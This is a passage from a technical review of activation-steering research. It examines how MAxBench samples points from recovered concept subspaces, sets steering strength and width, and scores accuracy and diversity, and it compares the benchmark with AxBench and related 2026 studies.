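Averages are also the most stable. If the sentences are independent, the mean of 100 activations scatters only a tenth as much as a single activation. Two sparse autoencoder training runs on the same data can give different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts would cause this even if training worked properly, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle among features. On this account, the individual features are arbitrary, but the space they span together is not. Factor analysis and MFA have a milder version of this ambiguity, because rotating the loadings within their subspace doesn't change the fit, so only the subspace as a whole is meaningful.

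Even a subspace can be unstable if its rank keeps one direction and drops another of equal strength. In the idealised case, the weekday circle has two equally strong axes. A rank-one fit keeps only a single line across the circle, and a small change in the sentences could turn that line to any angle. Ranks of two and four keep both directions in each equally strong pair they include, so they are safer choices for DAYS than one or three.

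## Drawing points from a recovered geometry and steering with them

A plane and a loop are hard to compare directly, because they differ in dimension and no single measure of distance or angle suits both. Appapogu and colleagues compare them by drawing random points from each recovered geometry, steering the model towards each point in the same way, and scoring the resulting text. The same method can be applied to any geometry from which points can be drawn, such as a polytope, where one could average the corners with random weights.

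The drawback is that a geometry does not determine how to sample points from it. On an infinite plane, for example, researchers must choose where to centre the points and how widely to spread them, so the test always evaluates the geometry and the sampling rule together.

### Sampling rules for flat shapes and curves

For an affine subspace, the rule is

p = Lz + b

where each of the k numbers in z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), here called the width. The samples form a cloud around the offset b that is equally wide in every direction of the basis. Real activations vary unequally, but the sampling rule gives PCA's sixteenth direction the same width as its first.

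For a linear subspace, b is zero and the samples are centered on the origin. DiffMean-r1 has a single direction, so its samples lie along one line through the origin and about half of them point away from the concept.

There are two ways to draw points using sparse autoencoder features. The first picks one feature at random for each sample and draws a point along its decoder vector, with a separate width for each feature. The second uses all k decoder vectors together as the columns of L. The second did slightly better overall, so Appapogu and colleagues used it for their main results. They did not make the decoder vectors perpendicular, so the cloud of samples is distorted when features are similar. For example, if two vectors have a cosine of 0.62, the samples spread about twice as far along the direction the vectors share as across it.

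For a spline through K values, they draw a number s uniformly between 0 and K. The whole part of s determines which of the K pieces of the curve the point is on, and the fractional part determines how far along it is. If Monday is 0 and Tuesday is 1, then s = 0.25 is a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, and s = 6.5 is halfway from Sunday back to Monday. Each piece is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its length, so samples are slightly denser between days that are close together.

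The spline needs no set spread, because a closed loop is finite and passes through the centroids. Results for a flat subspace depend much more on how the experimenter sets the spread.

### An earlier use of sampling

Zhao and colleagues had already sampled from a Gaussian distribution over directions. For each of 16 narrow concepts, such as "bird", GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fitted the concept and 5,000 that did not. The researchers then trained 1,000 classifiers per concept, each on 1,000 randomly drawn descriptions of each kind, and kept each classifier's weights as a concept vector. The mean and variance of each coordinate across these vectors define what they call the Gaussian Concept Subspace, from which they drew 1,000 new vectors within one standard deviation of the mean.

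They treated the coordinates as independent, so despite the name, the samples can vary in all d dimensions. They checked whether the new vectors resembled the original ones and classified the descriptions equally well. They also used the new vectors to steer models towards more joyful film reviews. They cautiously conclude that such vectors could balance steering performance with fluency.

Unlike the spread in MAxBench, this spread measures uncertainty about a single "bird" direction, because it comes from retraining the classifier on different selections of the same data. Larger selections would shrink it without reducing the variety of birds. Each vector drawn from this distribution is another estimate of how to steer towards birds in general, so there is no reason to expect one to favour owls and the next ducks.

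### Moving an activation towards a sample

Once they have a sample s, Appapogu and colleagues steer at the same layer that supplied the geometry. They replace the current activation h with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The strength α (alpha) is the fraction of the way the activation moves toward the sample. At α = 0 the activation doesn't change, and at α = 1 the sample replaces it.

They reduce α exponentially as the model writes, aiming to introduce the concept early and then let the model continue fluently and follow the instruction. For example, if α started at 0.6 and fell by 10% with each token, it would be about 0.21 after ten tokens and 0.07 after twenty. An animal named in the first few words can still influence the rest of the sentence, because later tokens attend to it.

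Most earlier steering methods add a vector instead:

h′ = h + αs

Additive steering is common for one-dimensional methods such as DiffMean-r1 and ReFT-r1, and often works well. But Appapogu and colleagues found that it made the output much less diverse, often limiting it to a few entities from the concept. This is a serious fault for a benchmark that measures coverage. They give no figures or explanation for this finding.

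The two formulas are more alike than they look, because

(1 − α)h + αs = (1 − α) × (h + (α / (1 − α))s)

Interpolating is the same as adding the sample at strength α/(1 − α) and then multiplying the result by 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the result points in the same direction as h + s but is half as long. If the two versions use matching strengths, only the length can explain a difference in diversity. A shorter activation may let the model's output vary more, because later layers add their updates to it and the same update has a larger relative effect. But Appapogu and colleagues do not say which strengths they compared, so the additive version may simply have steered more strongly.

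### Direction and length

The length (or norm) of an activation also matters for the quality of the generated text. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated length from direction in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on whole activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on length alone. The probes worked almost as well on rescaled activations as on whole ones but were close to useless on length alone, so the information about these concepts lies mainly in the direction.

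An additive step changes both at once, by amounts that depend on the starting activation. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length 200 at right angles to the activation:

| Length before | Length after | Cosine with the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 224 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 283 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 361 | 0.55 |

The shortest activation ends up much closer to the concept's direction than the longest one does. Interpolation has the same problem, because at α = 0.5 the cosines would be the same and the lengths half as large.

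Aparin and Gaintseva therefore also steered by setting the two quantities separately:

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

Here r is the original length, s is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and v is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the cosine between the steered activation and s, and β rescales the length. Changing β had little effect on the concept scores but a large effect on perplexity. With strong steering (γ = 0.7), β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every test, and modest lengthening reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Since 1.2 was the largest value tried, the best length could be greater.

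This may be a concern for MAxBench, because interpolation usually shortens activations. If h and s both have length 200 and are at right angles, their midpoint has length 141. Real activations often share a large common component, which reduces this shortening. The concepts in the study also had two sides, such as positive and negative sentiment, so it is unclear how much length matters when the goal is a varied set of animals.

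### Choosing the width

A width of 0.5 might be large in one model and negligible in another, so Appapogu and colleagues set σ by comparison with each model's ordinary activations:

1. Run the model on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a collection of prompts for testing assistants, and record the length of the activation at the last token of each.
2. Take the shortest and longest of these lengths as the acceptable range.
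3. Choose ten candidate widths from the bottom of the range to the top, each larger than the last by the same factor.
4. For each method and rank, with and without the offset, draw 500 samples at each width and count how many have lengths inside the range.
5. Keep the width with the largest share inside. If several widths tie, keep the largest.

Preferring large widths makes sense when several candidates fit equally well, because a wider cloud should cover more of the concept. They then choose α by trying a grid of values on five validation prompts and keeping the one that steers best. They test on five other prompts, sampling 30 points for each.

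The procedure is simple, but it can go wrong at high ranks. The typical length of a sample (its root mean square) is

√(|b|² + kσ²)

because every extra dimension adds another σ². Suppose real activations have lengths between 100 and 300 and the offset has length 150. The ten widths are then 100, 113, 128, 144, 163, 184, 208, 235, 266 and 300. If the offset is perpendicular to the basis, every sample has length 150 or more, so the only risk is that samples are too long. The smallest width, 100, is therefore the best candidate at every rank:

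| Rank | Typical length of a sample | Share inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 99% |
| 2 | 206 | 97% |
| 4 | 250 | 85% |
| 8 | 320 | 44% |
| 16 | 427 | 2% |

At rank 16, a width of 50 would put 96% of samples inside the range, but the candidate widths start at the length of the shortest real activation, which is more than 50.

Reducing α does not fully solve this, because it scales down the offset along with the random part. A typical sample has a cosine of 0.83 with the offset at rank 1 but 0.35 at rank 16, so at rank 16 most of the movement is in random directions within the subspace.

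A narrower range of real lengths makes the problem worse. If the lengths ran from 200 to 300, even the smallest width would give rank-16 samples a typical length of 814, and almost certainly none of the 500 would fall inside the range. All ten widths would tie, with no samples in range. Read literally, the tie rule would select the largest width, 300, giving samples a typical length of about 1,200, four times the length of the longest real activation. Appapogu and colleagues do not say what they do when no width fits. Their affine methods scored about as well at high ranks as at low ones, so either the problem was milder in the real models or the procedure they ran differs from the one they describe.

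Whether it arises may depend on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied widely across most layers of Gemma. If the same holds for the versions in MAxBench, the range is narrow for Llama and Qwen, so few widths will fit at high rank, and wide for Gemma, so the check will rule out few widths. The range depends only on the shortest and longest of the 805 activations, so one unusual prompt could change it considerably.

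Samples from a line through the origin cluster around zero, so many of them are too short. If real lengths are between 100 and 300, at most about 48% of the samples from a single direction fall in that range, whatever the width of the distribution.

A more basic problem is that the rule measures length from the origin, while a concept's spread is measured from its centre. The toy lion, owl and frog were about 4 units from the origin but only about 1 from their centroid. If every real activation in that model had a length of at least 3, the smallest candidate width would be 3, and most samples would land well outside the group of animals. Setting the width from the animals' distances to their centroid would avoid this, and the fit already provides the data needed.

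The check also applies to the sample s, but the later layers receive the mixture h′. For example, if the allowed range is 100 to 300, two perpendicular activations of length 120 both pass, but their midpoint has length about 85 and would fail.

### Ordinary length, unusual activation

Even a sample whose length is typical may be unlike anything the model computes from text. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied such points in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, with Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared natural activations with three kinds of artificial ones:

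- *Norm-matched* activations have random directions, and their lengths have the same mean and variance as natural lengths.
- *Shuffled* activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate.
- *Gaussian* activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariances as the natural ones.

They passed each activation through a layer and measured how much its length changed. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while shuffled and Gaussian ones grew less or shrank at many layers. Gaussian activations were harder to detect than shuffled ones, but at the best layer, this measurement alone would still rank a random natural activation and a random Gaussian one correctly 96.5% of the time in Qwen, 98.3% in Llama and 99.7% in OLMo. The norm-matched activations were easier to recognise because they lay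 outside the low-growth region that surrounds natural activations.

MAxBench's affine samples are cruder than these Gaussian activations because they vary in at most 16 dimensions, with the same width in each, whereas the Gaussian activations reproduced every covariance. The affine samples should therefore be at least as easy to tell from natural activations, even when their lengths are ordinary. Mixing a sample with the current activation should make the result more natural, particularly when α is small.

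An unnatural activation can still be useful for steering. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. In their account, activation space contains many basins, regions in which the layers bring nearby activations closer together. An unnatural sample may therefore move into a basin and still produce fluent text.

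They also found that a zone of strong stretching usually separates two natural activations, so the layers push them apart. Most pairs of artificial activations had no such zone between them and shared one basin. If sampled points behave like the artificial activations, two quite different samples could lead to the same animal, and widening the cloud might not make the text more varied. Nobody has tested this for MAxBench's samples.

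### A separate strength for each token

If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, the right distance to move it depends on where it starts. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. At layer 16, they subtracted the mean activation for English Wikipedia from the mean for Chinese Wikipedia and added the difference to activations from English text. They then checked whether the most probable next token was Chinese.

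To choose the strength for each token, they moved the activation along a circle towards Chinese in small steps and measured how much the output of the next few layers changed at each step. This is similar to the local sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues measured around the weekday loop. The output changes slowly inside a basin and quickly at its edge, so they stopped where it changed most slowly in the next basin. The table compares this rule with adding the plain difference, using a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and using the best strength for each token, found by trying different strengths. Each test set had 10,000 tokens, and the remaining predictions were neutral, such as punctuation.

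| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: still not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other web text: still not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| One tuned strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Next basin, per token | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best possible, per token | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The basin rule beat the tuned strength on both sets. It needed no tuning of its own, though it fell back to the tuned value in the rare cases where it found no second basin. The gain was small on Wikipedia, where the tuning data came from, and larger on other web text. On Wikipedia, the rule missed most of the possible improvement. The comparison also does not show whether the basins themselves caused the gain, because the only practical alternatives used the same strength for every token. A useful comparison would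 be to turn every activation to the same angle, as Aparin and Gaintseva did, since this also adapts the strength to each token.

The language regions also differed in size, with English, which dominates the training text, occupying the largest, and Chinese and Greek sharing the rest of the space that Finlayson and colleagues mapped. If animal regions are similarly unequal, with a large one for dogs and a small one for newts, sampling evenly over the subspace would produce far more dogs than newts, even if the subspace were recovered perfectly.

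## Scoring the steered text for accuracy and coverage

Appapogu and colleagues steer the model with thirty sampled points on each of five test prompts, which gives 150 texts for each combination of method, rank and incomplete version of a concept. A language model judges whether each text mentions the concept, reads well and still responds to the prompt. The researchers then measure how varied the mentions are across all 150 texts. They take the first three scores from AxBench and add the diversity score themselves.

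### Three scores and a harmonic mean

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on sets of 500 concepts. Its concepts come from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". A text either contains such a concept or it doesn't, so the benchmark doesn't measure variety.

They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B while the models answered instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales:

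- The concept score (C) rates how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruction score (I) rates how closely the answer relates to the instruction.
- The fluency score (F) rates how natural the language is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

AxBench score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Otherwise an answer gets 2 if all three scores are 2, 1.5 if one of them is 1, 1.2 if two are, and 1 if all three are. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to an answer that never mentions the concept but scores 2 on the other two, so a method could do well without steering at all.

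Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that asked for one overall rating. This failed because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction could otherwise score well. For example, they steered Gemma-2-9B towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" while it explained natural selection. One steering method produced fragments such as "a good time will be people!", which scored 1 for concept and 0 for both instruction and fluency. A prompted answer that compared natural selection to a sculptor at work scored 1 for concept and 2 for both instruction and fluency, or 1.5 overall.

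### What AxBench found in 2025

For every concept, Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 strengths for each steering method on five instructions, then scored the method on five others. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text. The table gives averages over two layers of each model. A detection value of 1 means the method always ranks a text with the concept above one without it, and 0.5 is chance.

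| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every steering method on average. GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698 at layer 10) but scored far lower on the larger one (0.401 against 1.072 at layer 31). The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Sakata and colleagues found a similar but less stark gap between reading a category and changing it.

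The prompting result has held up when repeated. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used prompts of 93 tokens on average and scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, where the original score was 1.075. But the ranking of methods has since changed:

- *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the autoencoder scores by choosing features for their effect on the output. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, autoencoders then led the methods that work on activations.
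- *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.
- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering to imitate the effect of a prompt on the activations and beat prompting itself at layer 20 of both models. The gain came from higher concept scores, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

It is therefore out of date to cite AxBench as showing that steering cannot match prompting.

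*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for using concepts that are often very narrow and are not organised by topic or level of detail. MAxBench avoids this problem by using familiar concepts, most of them with categories. The paper also objects that AxBench samples its test instructions instead of designing them to test particular concepts. This objection applies to MAxBench too, which draws its five test prompts at random from AlpacaEval.

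### Entropy as a measure of variety

A model that mentions a lion in all 150 texts could get a perfect AxBench score for ANIMALS. To detect this, Appapogu and colleagues use the judge model to extract every animal from every text and assign each to a category. They pool all the mentions and compute the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of mentions that go to one animal, or to one category. If every mention is the same, H is 0. If the mentions are spread evenly over n animals, H is log n. The effective rank used the same formula, and exp(H) can similarly be read as an effective number of animals.

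They divide each entropy by a constant that is meant to represent the highest possible value:

category diversity = H(categories) / log(K + 1)

instance diversity = H(instances) / log Z

K is the number of categories in the dataset. The extra category is "other", for mentions such as dragons that fit none of them. Z is the number of possible instances if that number is known and smaller than the number of texts, as with the seven days of the week. Otherwise, Z is the number of texts, 150. Appapogu and colleagues justify this choice by noting that the texts contain fewer than one instance each on average. If texts often named several animals, instance diversity could exceed 1.

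The diversity score D is the sum of the two and is meant to run from 0 to 2. DAYS and YEARS have no categories, so for them D is twice the instance diversity. The overall score is then

MAxBench score = 4 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/I + 1/D)

Diversity can only be measured across texts, so this formula uses the averages of C, F and I over many texts. AxBench instead takes a harmonic mean for each text and then averages those means.

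The table works through four sets of 150 texts about animals. There are seven category slots, namely the six animal categories and "other".

| Mentions in 150 texts | Instance diversity | Category diversity | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per text, spread evenly over 30 animals in 5 slots | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.51 |
| One per text, the same 30 animals, but 121 texts name the lion | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Only 10 texts name an animal, all different, spread evenly over 5 slots | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
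| Only 7 texts name an animal, one from each slot | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

In the first row, instance diversity is ln 30 / ln 150 and category diversity is ln 5 / ln 7. The second row has the same 30 animals, so counting distinct animals would not distinguish it from the first. But its exp(H) is only 3.1, so the texts are about as varied as if they named three animals equally often.

The last two rows show the measure's weakness. It ignores texts without an animal, so a method that fails in 140 of 150 cases still scores 1.29. For DAYS, seven texts that each name a different day would give a full score of 2, even if the other 143 named none.

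D therefore means little without the concept score. Suppose every mention in the first and third rows earns a concept score of 2, fluency averages 2 and instruction-following averages 1.5. The concept score then averages 2 in the first row and 0.13 in the third, and the MAxBench scores are 1.72 and 0.42. The combined score is much lower for the third row, but the diversity scores alone would make the two methods look similar.

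The constants also give different concepts different maximum scores. A method that names only the instances in the dataset, all equally often, gets an instance diversity of 0.68 for the 30 animals but 0.61 for the 21 vehicles. Its category diversity is 0.92 for ANIMALS but 0.86 for VEHICLES, because it never uses the "other" category. To get a category diversity of 1 for ANIMALS, a method has to produce "other" animals, such as dragons, as often as it produces mammals. Differences of a few hundredths between concepts are therefore uninformative, although two methods tested on the same concept have the same maximum score.

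### What counts as a mention

Appapogu and colleagues used Qwen-3.6-27B, an openly available model, as the judge. They print their prompts in full, and the prompts define the scores more precisely than the scores' names do.

The concept prompt differs for each concept. A text gets 2 if it uses a relevant word in its intended sense, 1 if the word appears only in another sense, and 0 if there is no such word. For example, "He drives a Jaguar" gets 1 for ANIMALS. In AxBench, a 1 instead means that the text includes the concept only minimally or awkwardly.

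The lists of relevant words are broad. For VEHICLES they include "road", "street", "traffic" and "ride", for PLANTS "seed", "garden" and "forest", and for COUNTRIES "national", "foreign" and "border". A text about walking down a street gets the full score for VEHICLES even if it mentions no vehicle. Ordinary answers must contain such words fairly often, but the published results don't include unsteered text, so readers cannot tell how much of a concept score is due to steering. The problem should be smaller for DAYS, where the list is short, although it includes "weekend".

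Appapogu and colleagues use the concept score to measure exclusivity, but it only reflects how many of the sampled points yield the concept. The judge does not check for other concepts in the same text, so "An owl crossed Japan in a truck" would get 2 for each of ANIMALS, COUNTRIES and VEHICLES.

A separate set of prompts extracts the mentions for the diversity score, with different rules:

- **Non-literal uses count in full for most concepts.** A Jaguar car is recorded as a big cat, "train your model" as a train, and "she blossomed" as a flower.
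- **General words count as instances.** "Creature", "beast" and "mammal" are three different animals for this purpose, and a labrador is a different animal from a dog.
- **Only four-digit years count for YEARS.** "The 1980s" and "every year" get a concept score of 2 but add nothing to diversity.
- **"Weekday", "weekend", "daily" and "someday" count for DAYS.** The normalising constant allows for only the seven named days. If nine such terms appeared equally often, D would be 2.26, above its supposed maximum.

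The concept and diversity scores can therefore disagree in either direction. A text can raise the diversity score for animals without mentioning a real one, and a text full of references to years can leave the diversity score for years unchanged. General words are also much easier to produce than specific animal names such as "newt", so some of the measured diversity of animals may come from varied wording rather than different animals. Publishing the extracted mentions with the scores would let readers see whether a value of 0.7 came from thirty species or from synonyms.

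### What counts as following the instruction and writing fluently

The instruction score depends on whether the text could be the beginning of the requested kind of response. Wrong facts, missing details and truncation don't lower it, and neither does an irrelevant opening if the rest attempts the task. An answer that credits an owl with the discovery of penicillin would therefore earn 2 each for concept, instruction and fluency. This leniency is reasonable in a test of representations, because a steered model has to fit the animal into its answer, but it means that a high MAxBench score doesn't show that the steered answers are useful.

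The fluency prompt is much stricter. A text scores 0 if it contains three or more names of the same type, listed or run together without normal sentence structure, or if its opening has more than one small piece of garbling, however well it continues. The rule about openings suits MAxBench because its steering strength decays, so the opening words should be damaged most. The rule about names penalizes the obvious way to cheat on diversity, which is to recite a list of animals.

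The penalty applies only to the text with the list, and the diversity score still counts every name in it. Suppose 149 texts name only the lion and one text lists all 30 animals in the dataset. Without the list, D and the MAxBench score would both be 0. With it, instance diversity is 0.20, category diversity is 0.32 and D is 0.52. If the concept score is 2 and instruction-following averages 1.5, the MAxBench score rises to about 1.1, while average fluency falls by only about 0.01. The case is extreme, but a few broken texts could inflate the diversity score of a method whose other texts are repetitive. Counting each text's mentions as shares that add up to 1 would limit the effect of any one text.

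As in AxBench, the judge gives a short reason with each score. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges do not always agree with people.

### How the scores vary together

If two scores always rose and fell together, one of them would be redundant. Appapogu and colleagues checked for this redundancy with Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of values, across all their models, methods, concepts, ranks and incomplete versions.

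The concept score had some positive correlation with both instance and category diversity. The explanation given is that diversity can reach its maximum only if every text contains the concept. The formulas don't quite support this, since seven mentions are enough for full category diversity. A weaker version holds, because with only m mentions, instance diversity for animals cannot exceed ln m / ln 150. A method that rarely produces an animal therefore has a lower maximum instance diversity.

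In MAxBench's pooled data, the concept score correlated negatively with the instruction score, which suggests that steering more strongly towards the concept makes it harder for the model to stay on topic. Some of the correlation could instead come from differences between models, for instance if one model is both easy to steer and poor at following instructions. AxBench gives more direct evidence because it varied only the steering strength, and greater strength lowered the instruction score for every method.

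Fluency correlated only weakly with the other scores. Overall, the correlations justify reporting the components separately, particularly because strong steering with little variety can produce the same MAxBench score as weaker steering with more variety.

### Instances that were not in the data

The diversity score does not distinguish instances from the dataset, such as "lion", from new ones, such as "tiger". To test whether the recovered representations generalize beyond the instances used to find them, Appapogu and colleagues also counted unseen instances for the four concepts with categories. They gave the judge model a list of known instances and the instances it had extracted from the steered texts, and asked which extracted instances were not on the list. They told the judge to ignore general terms and allow for small changes in word form, but not to match synonyms.

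The main text and the appendix describe the list differently. In the main text, it contains the instances used for fitting in that version of the dataset, so "owl" would count as unseen if the birds had been left out. In the appendix, the list is the whole dataset, so "owl" would never count as unseen. Using the first list partly tests whether a method recovers what the researchers withheld, whereas using the second tests only for instances they never collected.

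They report the average count for each concept, at one rank per method. The table averages these counts over the four concepts.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean-r1 | 33 | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| ReFT-r1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| MFA | 52 | 14 | 28 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35 | 53 | 24 | 20 (without PLANTS) |
| Factor analysis | 59 | 26 | 20 | 28 |
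| Schatten probe | 52 | 24 | 19 | 26 |
| Linear probe | 55 | 23 | 14 | 23 |
| PCA | 46 | 29 | 18 | 23 |
| DiffMean over pairs | 62 | 30 | 18 | 27 |

Every method, including those fitted only to the concept's own sentences, produced some instances that were not in its training examples. This is the best evidence in MAxBench that a subspace fitted to 30 animals or fewer can make the model produce others.

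Appapogu and colleagues single out the unsupervised methods, particularly factor analysis and MFA, for the highest counts. If sparse autoencoders are included, an unsupervised method had the highest count in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and concept, with one tie. But DiffMean over pairs, which uses labels, has the highest average on Gemma-3-1B, and PCA, which doesn't use labels, never leads. MFA and the autoencoders more likely did well because they learned from general text, which contains many more animals than the dataset, than because they don't use labels. This doesn't explain the high counts for factor analysis, which was fitted to the same sentences as PCA.

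MFA's results also vary widely between concepts, which its averages obscure. On Llama, it produced 64 unseen animals and 40 unseen plants, but only 4 countries and 3 vehicles, probably because MAxBench keeps only one region per concept.

The counts are easier to achieve than they look. The 30 animals include the axolotl and the anglerfish but not the dog or the cat. The vehicles include the funicular but not the boat or the motorcycle, and the countries leave out Russia and the United Kingdom. A model steered only towards animals in general may well write "dog", which counts as unseen. Synonyms don't match, so "plane" can also count as unseen when the list has "airplane". Because the extraction accepts non-literal uses, a sentence about Python programming can add a snake to the count.

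The results are totals rather than shares, so a method that mentions animals in more texts has more chances to produce a withheld one. ReFT-r1's counts may be low partly because it rarely produced the concept. It is also unclear whether repeated mentions of one animal count once or every time. If they count every time, a method could score 60 by writing "dog" in 60 texts. A stricter test would count how many different withheld instances each method recovers, such as how many of the five birds appear when the method was fitted without any birds.

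## Which geometries steered best

Among the steering methods in MAxBench, the five affine ones that centre their samples on the concept's mean activation did best on three of the four models. Prompting beat them all on the three larger models but lost to nearly every method on the smallest.

Appapogu and colleagues also ran three baselines. For prompting, they told the model to talk about the concept. For the isotropic baseline, they drew points around the concept's mean in every direction of activation space, so it has a centre but no basis. For the embedding baseline, they fitted the concept to the model's input vectors for the names of its instances, without any surrounding sentence. The table gives mean MAxBench scores over the six concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2.

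| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean over pairs | 1.59 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.24 | 1.22 ± 0.47 | 1.26 ± 0.29 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.25 | 1.23 ± 0.45 | 1.25 ± 0.29 |
| PCA | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.44 ± 0.28 | 1.18 ± 0.48 | 1.24 ± 0.30 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 ± 0.12 | 1.38 ± 0.31 | 1.21 ± 0.45 | 1.22 ± 0.32 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 ± 0.13 | 1.35 ± 0.33 | 1.17 ± 0.50 | 1.24 ± 0.30 |
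| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 ± 0.17 | 0.92 ± 0.64 | 0.84 ± 0.44 | 1.30 ± 0.20 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 ± 0.24 | 1.25 ± 0.19 | 1.12 ± 0.32 | 0.89 ± 0.31 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 1.04 ± 0.16 | 1.14 ± 0.22 | 1.10 ± 0.33 | 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 1.02 ± 0.24 | 0.78 ± 0.42 | 0.60 ± 0.36 |
| Isotropic | 1.39 ± 0.29 | 0.63 ± 0.51 | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 0.31 ± 0.21 |
| Embedding | 1.15 ± 0.39 | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 1.00 ± 0.28 |
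| Prompting | 0.98 ± 0.32 | 1.75 ± 0.08 | 1.71 ± 0.10 | 1.61 ± 0.10 |

The five affine methods differ by at most 0.10 on any model, which is less than any of their standard deviations. But those standard deviations mostly reflect differences between concepts. On Llama, for example, the standard deviation for DiffMean over pairs is 0.47 across all six concepts and 0.01 on DAYS alone. A method could therefore beat another by 0.05 on every concept and still look tied with it in this table.

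On DAYS with Gemma-3-27B, factor analysis scored 1.84 ± 0.01 and DiffMean over pairs scored 1.76 ± 0.03, which is a real difference. On Llama the order reversed, with factor analysis at 1.80 and DiffMean at 1.81. None of the five methods leads across models, so these scores don't justify preferring any one of them.

### A single direction against a subspace

The five affine multidimensional methods consistently scored higher than the one-dimensional ones. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that this is true of multidimensional methods in general, but it fails for sparse autoencoder features on Gemma-3-1B, where DiffMean-r1 was slightly better, and for the mixture of factor analysers on Gemma-3-27B and Llama. Shafran and colleagues proposed that mixture because they expected local subspaces to account for structures that isolated directions miss. In MAxBench, it had the best steering score on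 Qwen but one of the worst on Llama. Its concept score on Gemma-3-27B was 0.74 ± 0.69, a spread wide enough to suggest that the selected region suited some concepts but not others.

The advantage of the affine methods lies mainly in how often the concept appears:

| Model | Concept, DiffMean-r1 | Concept, DiffMean over pairs | Diversity, DiffMean-r1 | Diversity, DiffMean over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
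| Gemma-3-1B | 0.63 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.75 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.52 |

The abstract of *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* presents sampling from a subspace as a way to get diverse behaviour that one-dimensional steering cannot give. In MAxBench, where the direction is sampled too, the gain in diversity is modest. (Diversity scores ignore texts without the concept, so the true gap in coverage is probably larger.)

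About half of DiffMean-r1's samples point away from the concept, which may explain its low concept scores more simply than its geometry does. If all of those samples fail, the concept score cannot exceed 1, however good the direction is. To correct roughly for this, we can double the concept score, keep the other three scores unchanged and recompute the harmonic mean. The table applies this correction and computes every harmonic mean from the published averages, so even its uncorrected figures differ slightly from the official ones.

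| Model | DiffMean-r1 as tested | DiffMean-r1, concept score doubled | DiffMean over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.35 |

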